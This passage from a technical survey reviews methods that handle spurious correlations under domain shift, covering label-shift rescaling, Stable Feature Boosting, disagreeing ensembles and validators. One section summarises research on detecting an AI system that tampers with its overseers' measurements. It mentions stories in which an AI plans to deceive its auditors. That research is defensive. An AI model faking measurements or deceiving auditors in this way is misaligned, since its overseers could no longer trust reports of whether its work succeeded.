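| Waterbirds | 93.2 | 95.2 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 95.9 | 95.6 | 80.8 | 84.7 | 51.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.7 | 82.6 | 68.6 | 76.3 | 63.8 |
| CivilComments | 88.0 | 85.0 | 68.3 | 79.3 | 74.9 |

TTLSA improved average accuracy only on Waterbirds, the one dataset here whose test set breaks the correlation. On CelebA, it lowered accuracy on blond men from 84.7% to 51.3%. Blond men are as rare in the test set as in training, so the rescaling makes the model more likely to label ambiguous portraits of men "not blond", which favours average accuracy over accuracy on this group. Sun and colleagues therefore leave out EM when the goal is worst-group accuracy.

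Rescaling can't explain all of the gain on Waterbirds. Compared with logit adjustment alone, accuracy rose by 5 points for landbirds on water and by 4 points for waterbirds on water. When the background is clear, rescaling to new frequencies can only move uncertain predictions for birds on water from one type to the other, which should raise accuracy for one group and lower it for the other. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from differences between the trained models.

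The main practical obstacle is the need for shortcut labels. Sun and colleagues tested a variant that predicts missing shortcut labels from the available ones, and kept the labels for only 6% of the training examples. Worst-group accuracy was 91.3% on Waterbirds, but it fell from 79.3% to 66.6% on CivilComments. The validation data still had all their shortcut labels.

### Stable Feature Boosting: learning the shortcut again

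Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, avoid shortcut labels by using several labelled source domains. If the relation between colour and label differs from one source to the next, the data themselves show that colour is unstable. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), has four steps:

1. Train a network on all the sources with its features split into two parts. A penalty, such as the one from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), keeps the relation between the first part and the label the same in every source. The second part may relate to the label differently in each.
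2. Calibrate the classifier that uses only the stable features, and apply it to the target images to get pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new classifier to predict these pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct the new classifier for errors in the pseudo-labels, and combine it with the stable one.

The correction makes it possible to learn an accurate colour rule from inaccurate pseudo-labels. Let s be the stable features, u the unstable ones and ŷ the pseudo-label, and let a and b be the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on classes 1 and 0. Then

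q(y = 1 | u) = ( q(ŷ = 1 | u) + b − 1 ) / ( a + b − 1 )

logit q(y = 1 | s, u) = logit q(y = 1 | s) + logit q(y = 1 | u) − logit q(y = 1)

where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

In Colored MNIST, for example, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so the stable classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.75 or 0.25. SFB uses these probabilities as soft pseudo-labels, whose accuracy on each class is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Suppose red was associated with class 1 in the source domains, but only 10% of red target digits belong to class 1. The pseudo-labels for red digits then average 0.1 × 0.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.40. The correction turns this into (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.10, the true proportion.

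If a red digit's shape gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, the odds for class 1 are 3 to 1 from shape and 1 to 9 from colour. Multiplying them gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25. Predicting from colour, using its new correlation with class, is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape.

The formulas require the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label. Among digits of the same class, for example, colour must not indicate whether the shape is easy to recognise. Real photographs can violate this condition. Suppose that half the target birds on each background are waterbirds, and that the stable classifier's pseudo-labels are right for 80% of landbirds on either background, but for 90% of waterbirds on water and only 70% on land, perhaps because it recognises swimming birds more easily. SFB would then find a false correlation, estimating that waterbirds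 make up 58% of the birds on water and 42% of those on land.

Eastwood and colleagues also show that the condition cannot simply be dropped. Suppose a stable and an unstable feature are independent, and each is either on or off. One label is positive when both features are on, and another is positive when only the stable feature is on. Both labels have the same relation to the stable feature and the same unlabelled data, but opposite relations to the unstable feature, so no algorithm could determine from this information which label applies.

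### How well Stable Feature Boosting works

Eastwood and colleagues trained on two versions of Colored MNIST and tested on targets with different correlations between colour and label. Each column is labelled with the share of target digits whose colour matches the label as it did in the sources, and the entries are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 88.5 | 52.5 | 16.4 |
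| Source-only, then pseudo-labelling | 90.0 | 50.1 | 9.9 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 69.9 | 69.6 |
| IRM, then pseudo-labelling | 89.4 | 63.5 | 87.2 |
| SFB | 90.5 | 69.2 | 88.7 |

When the correlation between colour and label was reversed, ordinary pseudo-labelling made the source-only network worse and the IRM network much better. But it lowered the IRM network's accuracy by 6 points when colour was uninformative. SFB stayed close to IRM on that target. On the other two, it came close to the 90% accuracy that the best use of colour allows.

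SFB reached 78.0% accuracy on the reversed target with a single round of pseudo-labelling and no calibration or error correction. Adding the correction raised this to 83.4%, and also calibrating the stable classifier raised it to 84.9%. The rest of the gain came from repeating the procedure with the improved predictions as pseudo-labels, a step the theory doesn't cover. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Eastwood and colleagues chose the training settings using labelled target images, as is usual for Colored MNIST.

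On PACS, where the style changes, adaptation added 2 to 3 points in each of the four target domains. SFB also raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% on an artificial dataset that violates the independence condition. On Camelyon17, however, it reached 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for source-only training. Eastwood and colleagues expect SFB to help only where stable features already outperform source-only training, and IRM did not outperform it on this dataset.

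### Several shortcuts at once

TTLSA needs a frequency for every combination of label and shortcut value. This becomes impractical when the shortcut is a patient's age, or age, sex and imaging angle together. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, replace the table of frequencies with a function. Their method, Generalized Prevalence Adjustment (GPA), estimates q(y | z), the probability of each label given the shortcut, and predicts with

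q(y | x, z) ∝ q(y | z) × p(y | x, z) / p(y | z)

One network learns the ratio on the right from the source data and then stays fixed. A second, smaller network represents q(y | z), and EM fits it to the unlabelled target images. In the bird example, the ratio is 0.30/0.10 = 3 for waterbird and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for landbird. Multiplying both by the target value of 0.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 again gives a probability of 0.79 for waterbird.

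The Conditional Probability Shift Model, introduced in *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), also estimates q(y | z) by EM, using a regression model. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) makes the same assumption that the distribution of inputs within each group stays fixed across domains. Its example is symptoms that depend on age and disease in the same way everywhere.

Nguyen and colleagues tested GPA on melanoma detection in about 70,000 skin images from several clinics, with age, sex and body part as possible shortcuts, and on pneumonia detection in chest X-rays. They measured the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. GPA matched or beat the other methods on skin images and beat them on X-rays. The other methods included DANN and CORAL, which also received unlabelled target images. The targets were separate clinics and X-ray collections,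 unlike the resampled CheXpert targets. But the share of melanomas ranged from almost zero to 40% across the skin datasets, so some of GPA's benefit on skin images may come from correcting class frequencies rather than the shortcut.

GPA can also run without recorded shortcut values in the target data. Training sometimes replaces these values with a placeholder, so the network learns to predict without them. In this mode, GPA estimates only the overall class frequencies q(y). It therefore assumes ordinary label shift, and a broken correlation violates that assumption if the shortcut is visible in the image. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless found that leaving out the shortcut values reduced accuracy only slightly.

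All of these methods except SFB require someone to name the shortcuts in advance. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues) studies the case where the subgroup whose frequency changes is hidden. It proves that unlabelled target data can still determine the best predictor if the source data also include certain extra variables, called concepts and proxies.

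### When a group has no source examples

Rescaling divides by each group's source frequency. If waterbirds on land make up 5% of the source and 25% of the target, the factor is 5. If they make up 0.1% of the source, the factor is 250, and a source of 5,000 images contains only five examples from which to learn what the group looks like. If the source contains none, the classifier gives the group a probability of zero, and the correction is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. EM cannot help, because an estimate that starts at zero stays at zero, so the algorithm has to assign the target's waterbirds on land to the other groups.

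Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, show that subtraction can replace division when exactly one group is missing. In their version of Waterbirds, the source has no waterbirds on water. Every source bird on water is therefore a landbird, while the target has both types. If the method knows what landbirds on water look like and how common they are in the target, whatever remains must be waterbirds:

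q(waterbird | x, water) = 1 − r × p(x | landbird, water) / q(x | water)

Here r is the share of landbirds among target birds on water. Ying and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two distributions by training a classifier to distinguish source photographs with water from target photographs with water. Suppose r is 50%, and a certain kind of photograph makes up 2% of the source landbirds on water but 10% of the target photographs with water. The probability that such a target photograph shows a waterbird is 1 − 0.5 × 0.02/0.10 = 90%. On land, where the source has both types of bird, an ordinary label-shift correction is enough.

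The difficulty is finding r. Unlabelled data can determine it if some photographs could only show landbirds. Ying and colleagues call such photographs an anchor set. Suppose no waterbird looks like a hummingbird, and hummingbirds make up 20% of source landbirds on water but 10% of all target birds on water. Landbirds must then be half of the target birds on water. Without an anchor set, the same photographs could come from a larger share of landbirds and a smaller share of waterbirds that look rather different. A complete correlation removes two groups, so the same subtraction would need an anchor set on each background.

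Ying and colleagues compared their method with source-only training and with a label-shift correction that ignores the background. Their method was the most accurate in most of their tests on Waterbirds, especially when the source contained many landbirds on water. It could do worse than both alternatives when the source or the target contained very few landbirds on land or very few waterbirds on land.

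### What each method needs

| Method | Shortcut labels | Labelled source domains | What must stay the same | Missing source groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTLSA | Source | One | Look of each group | None allowed |
| SFB | None | Several | Relation of stable features to the label | Allowed if the stable classifier still works |
| GPA | Source and, for the full version, target | One or more | Look of each group | None allowed |
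| Ying et al. | Source and target | One | Look of each group | One, with an anchor set |

SFB can handle a missing group because it uses the target data to learn how the shortcut relates to the label. However, it needs source domains in which the shortcut behaves differently, and it tolerates label shift less well than TTLSA and GPA, which allow for it. If waterbirds become rarer, a bird with an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a waterbird than before, so even the relation between shape and label changes.

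A change in image style is a problem for methods that assume each group looks the same in the source and target. Sun and colleagues say that TTLSA is unlikely to help with shifts that a change in group frequencies cannot describe. For instance, if a second hospital uses a different scanner, its images may resemble those of one source group more than another. EM would then estimate a change in the mix of patients even if only the scanner differed.

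## What can be done when the shortcut fits every source label?

When a spurious correlation holds for every source example, there are no exceptions to reweight. Ensembles trained to disagree can still find the signal, and a few target labels can then identify the classifier that uses it. In one experiment on a version of Waterbirds without exceptions, this approach reached 82% worst-group accuracy, compared with about 35% for an ordinary ensemble. Success depends on how often the shortcut and the signal predict different labels in the target, and each method makes a different assumption about that frequency.

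### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out source data. Which one it returns can depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed. When the team retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging and language, changing only such details, the models were about equally accurate on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe what they had learned.

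They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the most accurate classifier for the source has to use the shortcut. One of their examples is a skin lesion network that relied on the ink doctors use to mark suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the image doesn't show, so ignoring the ink would have lowered accuracy on the source. Colored MNIST, with its noisy labels, also fits this description. In Waterbirds with complete correlation, by contrast, a classifier that used only the bird could be just as accurate on the source as one that used the background, because the source has no photographs in which the two would give different answers.

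Holding out part of the source data for validation does not help, since the held-out photographs come from the same two groups. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make the general argument in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that any two classifiers with source error below some small ε make nearly the same predictions on source data, so no amount of source data gives a reason to prefer one.

Unlabelled target images can show that two classifiers differ even when both fit every source label. In Lee and colleagues' example, every source cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and the target includes a cow in a desert. A classifier based on the animal and one based on the scenery give different predictions for this photograph. But the photograph would look the same whether its label referred to the animal or the scenery, so choosing the right classifier requires a label or some other information from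 outside the data.

### Three ways to make classifiers disagree

The three main methods all minimise a loss of the form

loss = source classification loss of every classifier + λ × disagreement loss on the target

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, gives one network two or more output layers, called heads, which share the same features. Its disagreement loss is the mutual information between two heads' predictions:

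MI = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / ( p₁(a) p₂(b) ) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability, averaged over the target images, that the first head predicts class a and the second predicts class b, and p₁ and p₂ are the averages for each head alone. The loss is zero when one head's prediction doesn't help to guess the other's. Lee and colleagues minimise mutual information rather than maximise disagreement because two heads that always make opposite predictions can rely on the same feature, and their mutual information is as high as that of two identical heads. A further term keeps each head's class frequencies on the target close to an assumed distribution, usually that of the source, so that no head can predict the same class for every image.

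Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which does ask for disagreement on every target image. For two classes, its loss on an image is

−ln [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are now the two models' probabilities for that image. The loss is close to zero only if both models are confident and predict different classes. D-BAT trains a first model on the source in the ordinary way, then trains a second one to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both at once was unstable.

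ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, requires disagreement on only some of the target images. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, and each training step then does the following:

1. For every target image in the batch, compute p₁(0) p₂(1) and p₁(1) p₂(0), the probabilities of the two possible kinds of disagreement.
2. For each kind, select the k images with the highest probability. By default, k is half the lower bound times the number of images.
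3. Train the heads to disagree in that way on the selected images.

The loss for two heads is

(1/k) Σ_{top k for (0,1)} [ −ln p₁(0) − ln p₂(1) ] + (1/k) Σ_{top k for (1,0)} [ −ln p₁(1) − ln p₂(0) ]

This is pseudo-labelling with a different label for each head. It strengthens the heads' existing disagreements and ignores the remaining target images. The bound starts at zero and rises steadily during training, so early mistakes affect few images. If one kind of conflict is much rarer than the other, a variant of the loss selects the images with the highest probability of either kind of conflict.

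### A target with few conflicts

A target of 100 photographs with a mix rate of 0.1 has 45 waterbirds on water, 45 landbirds on land, 5 waterbirds on land and 5 landbirds on water. The intended result is one head that follows the bird and another that follows the background. These heads disagree on the last 10 photographs. The table gives the disagreement loss for this pair, assuming that each head is 99% certain of every prediction, and for a pair that disagrees as often as needed to minimize the loss.

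| Disagreement loss | Intended pair | Pair with the demanded disagreement | Photographs on which that pair disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.33 | 0.00 | 50 |
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 0.02 | 100 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 10 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.04 | 50 |

The values are comparable only within a row. DivDis, D-BAT, and ACE with too high a bound favour a pair that disagrees on photographs where bird and background indicate the same label. The intended pair satisfies only ACE with a bound of 0.1.

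Daniels and colleagues prove the general version. A pair of heads that matches the two concepts perfectly minimises D-BAT's loss only if the mix rate is 1, and ACE's only if the bound for each kind of conflict is no higher than its true share. For DivDis, the two concepts have to be statistically independent in the target, which requires a mix rate of

r* = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

where a is the share of waterbirds and b the share of water backgrounds. If either share is one half, r* is 0.5. It can be quite different in other datasets. In the CelebA target with a mix rate of 0.5, nearly all conflicts are dark-haired women, and independence would require a rate of 0.59. When Daniels and colleagues raised the mix rate to 0.75, the class frequencies changed as well, and independence then required 0.75, so the assumption held there.

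A pair of heads can minimise the loss without being the right pair. If 50 of the 100 photographs were conflicts, a pair that disagreed on just ten of them would satisfy ACE's bound of 0.1. A low bound is therefore safe but gives the heads less to learn from. DivDis has a similar problem, because a head that gave every target image a probability of 50% would also reduce the mutual information to zero. ACE rules this out by requiring confident predictions on the images it selects.

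The source loss partly counteracts the effect of a wrong assumption. A target photograph of a waterbird on water looks much like the source photographs that the loss trains both heads to label "waterbird". The heads can disagree on it only if one can tell source from target. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT can satisfy its loss this way, without learning anything new about the objects, if recognising the domain is easier than learning a second feature.

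### Results from DivDis and D-BAT

Lee and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the shortcut fits every source label. On Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two ordinary networks trained independently from different random seeds reached 34.8%, and 36.0% when the experimenters used target labels to pick the better one. Picking helped little because both networks evidently followed the background. The unlabelled target data in this experiment had a mix rate of about 0.5, where DivDis's assumption holds.

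Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on ten-class coloured digits whose colour always matched the digit in the source and was random in the target. Source-only training reached 12.3% accuracy on the target, and the better of the two D-BAT models reached 90.2%. With random colours, about 90% of the target digits are conflicts, which is close to D-BAT's ideal. The team also joined each MNIST 0 to a photograph of a car and each 1 to a photograph of a truck in the source, and paired them at random in the target. D-BAT raised accuracy on the vehicles from 50.0% to 73.3%, although only half of these target images are conflicts. D-BAT therefore works to some extent at a lower mix rate, presumably because the source loss limits the unwanted disagreement.

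The unlabelled images don't have to come from the target. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled set with other CIFAR-10 classes, such as frogs and cats, D-BAT still reached 58.0%. On coloured digits, it reached 90.1% with unlabelled digits from other classes. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) trains ensembles whose members disagree without a separate set of unlabelled images.

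D-BAT barely improved accuracy when only the style of the images changed. With Office-Home's clip art and product pictures as the source and ordinary photographs as the target, it reached 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for source-only training. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1%, and DivDis reached 90.4%, both much higher than DANN or CORAL. One possible reason is that each hospital's staining gives a network several features that fit the source labels, and a second classifier can find one that also works on the target.

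Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) independently confirmed how much the mix rate matters. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, they varied it for the joined digits and vehicles. D-BAT did best when every unlabelled image was a conflict, and DivDis when half were. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from these values, and adjusting λ or adding more classifiers did not make up for the loss. For a simpler problem with points in a plane, they calculated that if half of the unlabelled points were conflicts, D-BAT's second classifier would be the exact reverse of the shortcut, and so would contradict the source labels.

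### ACE at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared all three methods on six datasets with complete correlation. The three simple datasets were points in a plane, MNIST digits joined to clothing, and MNIST digits joined to vehicles. The others were Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-class version of MultiNLI in which every contradiction in the source contains a negation word and no other source example does. For each dataset, they made targets with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and trained every method three times.

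They measured accuracy on both concepts. In Waterbirds, for example, one head should identify the bird and the other the background. Averaged over the six datasets, the ranking followed the theory closely:

- ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, and its accuracy fell as the rate rose.
- ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at rates of 0.5 and above, and did poorly below that.
- DivDis did best at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, and both did worse as the rate moved away from these values.

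D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suspect its sequential training is the cause. If neither concept is much easier to learn than the other, the first model uses a mixture of both, so a second model that disagrees with it doesn't isolate either concept.

For these comparisons, Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data from the target domain to decide which head represented which concept. The results therefore show whether the heads included a good classifier for each concept, but not whether a user without labels could have identified it.

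The same study tested the methods on the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, where 5% of the source photographs break the correlation. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the worst group, the standard deviation between runs is in brackets.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 (10.2) |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 (23.4) |
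| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 (8.1) |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 (12.8) |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 (2.3) |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat source-only training by almost 20 points in worst-group accuracy. Its lead of 3.2 points over DivDis is smaller than the variation between DivDis's runs, so the two recognised birds about equally well, but ACE was clearly better at separating out the background. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's worst-group accuracy was hardly better than that of source-only training, so the choice of bound mattered more than the choice between ACE and DivDis.

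The few exceptions in the source, such as waterbirds on land, make the task slightly harder for the head that should learn the background. This head must also fit the bird labels, which don't match the background in those images. When Daniels and colleagues gave this head true background labels, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, and ACE's worst-group accuracy rose from 70.9% to 75.6%.

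### Choosing among the classifiers

Once the heads disagree, a few labels can be enough to choose between them. If one head uses the bird and the other uses the background, only one will classify a waterbird on land correctly, so a single label shows which one it is. Lee and colleagues labelled the images on which the heads' predictions differed most. They used 16 labels by default, but one was enough for the joined digits and vehicles.

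Real heads also make other mistakes, so it helps to have more than one label. Suppose the head that follows the bird is right on 80% of the images where the two heads disagree. Choosing between the heads with one label then gives the right head 80% of the time, and choosing by the majority of 15 labels gives it more than 99% of the time.

Labelling random target images is less efficient. At a mix rate of 0.1, only one label in ten falls on a conflict on average, and 16 random labels would include no conflicts about 19% of the time. Even so, in Lee and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with four random target labels did better than both adding 128 labelled target images to ordinary training and retraining a network's last layer on 128 such images.

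The usual way to select images for labelling is to pick those on which a single model is least certain, but this would not find the conflicts. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this method fails when the model has learned a shortcut, because the model is then confident about images that it gets wrong. For example, a classifier that relies on the background confidently misclassifies a waterbird in a forest. Comparing it with a second classifier that disagrees flags the photograph for the user.

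Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose a head without any target labels. A heat map shows which part of a source image each head relies on, so a person can see that one head uses the digit and the other uses the vehicle. This works only if the shortcut and the signal are in different parts of the image. It would help when the shortcut is the background, but probably not with CelebA, where hair may be evidence of both hair colour and gender.

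### When the classifiers disagree over something irrelevant

Choosing between heads cannot help if none of them has learned the signal. Daniels and colleagues name this as one of the two basic limitations of ACE, along with its sensitivity to the bound. This can happen because heads can disagree using any feature that doesn't change their source predictions. For example, if all the source photographs are bright, one head might follow the background while the other follows the background except in dark photographs.

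Benoit and colleagues prove that there are very many such possibilities. For a target of n images and two classes, there is always a set of 2n − 1 labellings in which any two agree on at most half the images and none is more accurate than guessing. With two images whose true labels are (0, 0), these labellings are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A flexible enough network could fit the source labels and produce any of them on the target. Disagreement must therefore work only because the network tends to learn some features and not others.

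The choice of network therefore matters a great deal. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT with several architectures and forms of pretraining on Waterbirds with complete correlation and on Office-Home. The second-best network was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide, since the network that scored highest there did badly in every case. Adding classifiers did not help either. With its second-best network, D-BAT had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% on Waterbirds whether it used two classifiers or five.

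The best network also depends on the unlabelled data, so a network that works well for one target may not work for another. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same source. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet-18. With the other, the fully connected network fell to 55.4% and the ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%.

Daniels and colleagues suggest penalizing the distance between source and target features, to stop the heads from using features that only distinguish the domains. This could exclude the dark photographs in the example above. It would also bring back the risk of alignment, which is that the penalty can remove the signal and keep the shortcut.

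### Telling real success from faked measurements

Complete correlation also arises in the supervision of AI systems, where the shortcut can be a set of sensor readings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies a system whose overseers check its work with several measurements. On simple, trusted examples, the measurements are always correct, so "the task succeeded" and "all measurements are positive" fit every label equally well. On harder, untrusted examples, the system may have tampered with the measurements, so all of them can be positive even though the task failed. A detector has to tell these fake successes from real ones without any labels for the untrusted examples.

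One of their datasets consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In a fake success, the robber removes the diamond, but a hard rock and altered functions keep all three measurements positive. Another contains stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI system that has to reach a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive its auditors. GPT-4 also supplies the audit results and the true outcome.

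Daniels and colleagues applied ACE and DivDis to these two datasets, using the trusted examples as the source and the untrusted ones as the unlabelled target. Tampering can only make a bad outcome look good, since a real success already has positive measurements. ACE therefore needs only one kind of disagreement, in which the measurements are positive and the outcome is bad. This also makes it possible to choose a head without target labels, because the head that predicts failure wherever the two heads disagree must be the one that tracks the outcome.

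The score is the probability that a detector rates a random real success above a random fake one. An older method, probing for evidence of tampering, scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of it on the programs. On the stories, ACE scored well above two simple baselines but below the probe. DivDis also beat the baselines but scored lower than ACE, especially on the stories.

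The probe uses information that ACE ignores, which comes from failed tampering attempts that leave one measurement positive and another negative. Roger and colleagues train the probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then use it to recognise successful tampering. Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE could be useful against a system capable enough never to leave such traces, but they did not test this. Two other datasets in Roger and colleagues' collection would have been a more direct test, because failed attempts in them leave no strong evidence.

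Two features of the experiment favoured ACE. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake successes, which matches the bound of 0.1 that Daniels and colleagues used, but an overseer would not normally know this rate. The experimenters also designed or prompted the tampering in both datasets, and a real system might tamper in ways that its internal representations separate less clearly. But ACE did well even though the untrusted examples were harder throughout, which meant the heads could have disagreed based on difficulty instead of tampering.

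### Marking the relevant part of the image

People can also resolve the ambiguity before training, by indicating where in an image the signal is. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do this without any target data. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

1. People mark which patches of a few hundred source images belong to the object, and a small network learns to do the same for the remaining images.
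2. A generative model fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
3. Training pastes each object onto a background taken from an image of a randomly chosen class.

The last step creates the missing images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. For Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer used 287 marked images. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on a source with no exceptions. Chang and colleagues' method also edits foregrounds and backgrounds, but it needs an exact outline of the object in every training image.

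| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| CORAL | 22.0 | 65.0 |
| Chang et al. | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | 92.2 | 95.1 |

AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy is about 10 points higher than Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis on a source with the same complete correlation. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the methods may not explain the whole gap. The human help also differed, with DivDis using 16 labels from the target and AutoBackSwap using 287 rough outlines from the source.

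The quality of the filled-in background matters little. Filling it in with the image's average colour instead of a generative model lowered worst-group accuracy by about 2 points. Marking too little of the bird did much more harm than marking too much. If the marks leave out part of a waterbird, that part can remain in the background, and training may then paste it behind a landbird.

AutoBackSwap works only if the shortcut is in the background. Marking the face and hair in a CelebA portrait would keep the evidence of gender along with the hair colour. The person marking the images would also have to know in advance that the background was the problem. Disagreeing classifiers can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but only if the target contains images that break it.

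## How can a method be chosen without target labels?

Practitioners must choose an adaptation method and its settings, such as the alignment weight λ or the length of training. With target labels, they could measure each trained model's target accuracy and keep the best model. Without target labels, they use a validator, a score that they hope will rise and fall with target accuracy. Many validators cannot detect that a model relies on a shortcut, and several give higher scores to models that do. Even a few target labels can be much more informative. In the worked example below, seven labels are enough to pick the better of two classifiers about 96% of the time.

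### Why held-out source data favour the shortcut

The simplest validator is accuracy on held-out source data, which contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Suppose that 5% of source photographs break the correlation, and that a change of settings raises accuracy on these exceptions by 10 points but lowers it on the rest by one point. Source accuracy then falls by 0.45 points, so the validator rejects the change, even though it would raise accuracy by 4.5 points on a target where half the photographs break the correlation.

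*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on Waterbirds. During one phase of training, accuracy on validation birds with unusual backgrounds kept rising while accuracy on the other birds fell, which temporarily lowered the average. Early stopping based on average accuracy could therefore end training too soon.

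They also tuned three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts (MaskTune, LfF and JTT). When they chose settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with source-only training. They define the "price of unawareness" as the best attainable worst-group accuracy divided by the worst-group accuracy obtained this way. For a method that could reach 80% but only reaches 60%, the ratio is 1.33.

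Their own method, TAB, has no settings to tune. It trains a first network, records each training image's loss throughout, and uses these records to split each class into two clusters. It then repeats images from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, and trains a second network on the rebalanced data.

Another method uses exceptions to the spurious correlation in the validation data. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) divides these data into inferred environments with different mixes of groups, divides each environment again by label, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on its worst part. This requires enough exceptions to measure accuracy reliably. With ten images in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 13 percentage points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,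 Clever Hans* (2026) reports validation scores that overestimated test performance and attributes this to such small groups. When the correlation is complete, there are no exceptions for either TAB or this validator to use.

### Scoring a confident shortcut classifier

The worked example from the discussion of alignment shows how other validators would behave. In that example, the signal is right 90% of the time in both domains, while the shortcut is right 95% of the time in the source and 50% in the target. One classifier uses only the signal and the other only the shortcut, and they give their predictions probabilities of 90% and 95%, respectively.

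Importance-weighted validation tries to correct the source error for the shift. It gives each held-out source example the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x):

estimated target error = source average of w(x) × (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if right)

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that this estimate is correct on average under covariate shift, provided that every kind of target input also occurs in the source. The worked example has noisy labels, so p(y | x) changes and the covariate shift condition fails. Signal and shortcut conflict on 14% of source examples and 50% of target examples, so source examples where they conflict get a weight of about 3.6 and the rest get about 0.6. But when they conflict in the source, the shortcut is usually right, so the weighting widens its lead over the signal from 5 points to 18.

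The weighting works when the labels are clean. For example, if the bird is always clear, and 5% of source photographs and 50% of target photographs break the correlation, each exception in the source has a weight of 50% / 5% = 10. The estimated error of a background rule is then 5% × 10 = 50%, which is correct. If the source contains no exceptions, the estimated error is zero for both the bird rule and the background rule.

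Deep embedded validation (DEV), proposed by You et al., computes the weights from the network's features instead of the images. A small classifier learns to distinguish source features from target features, and its probabilities determine the weights. Adaptation has usually brought the two sets of features closer together, so the weights vary less and the estimate is more stable. However, DEV requires the label to depend on the features in the same way in both domains. This condition fails if the network encodes only the background, even when labels are clean. If half the photographs in each domain show water, every weight is 1, and DEV estimates the target error as 5%, the source error, when it is actually 50%.

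DEV also applies a correction that divides by the variance of the weights. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) point out in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that the score can become extremely large when this variance is low. Their variant, DEVN, rescales the weights to avoid this.

Other validators can work from the unlabelled target images alone:

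- Prediction entropy is low when the model is confident.
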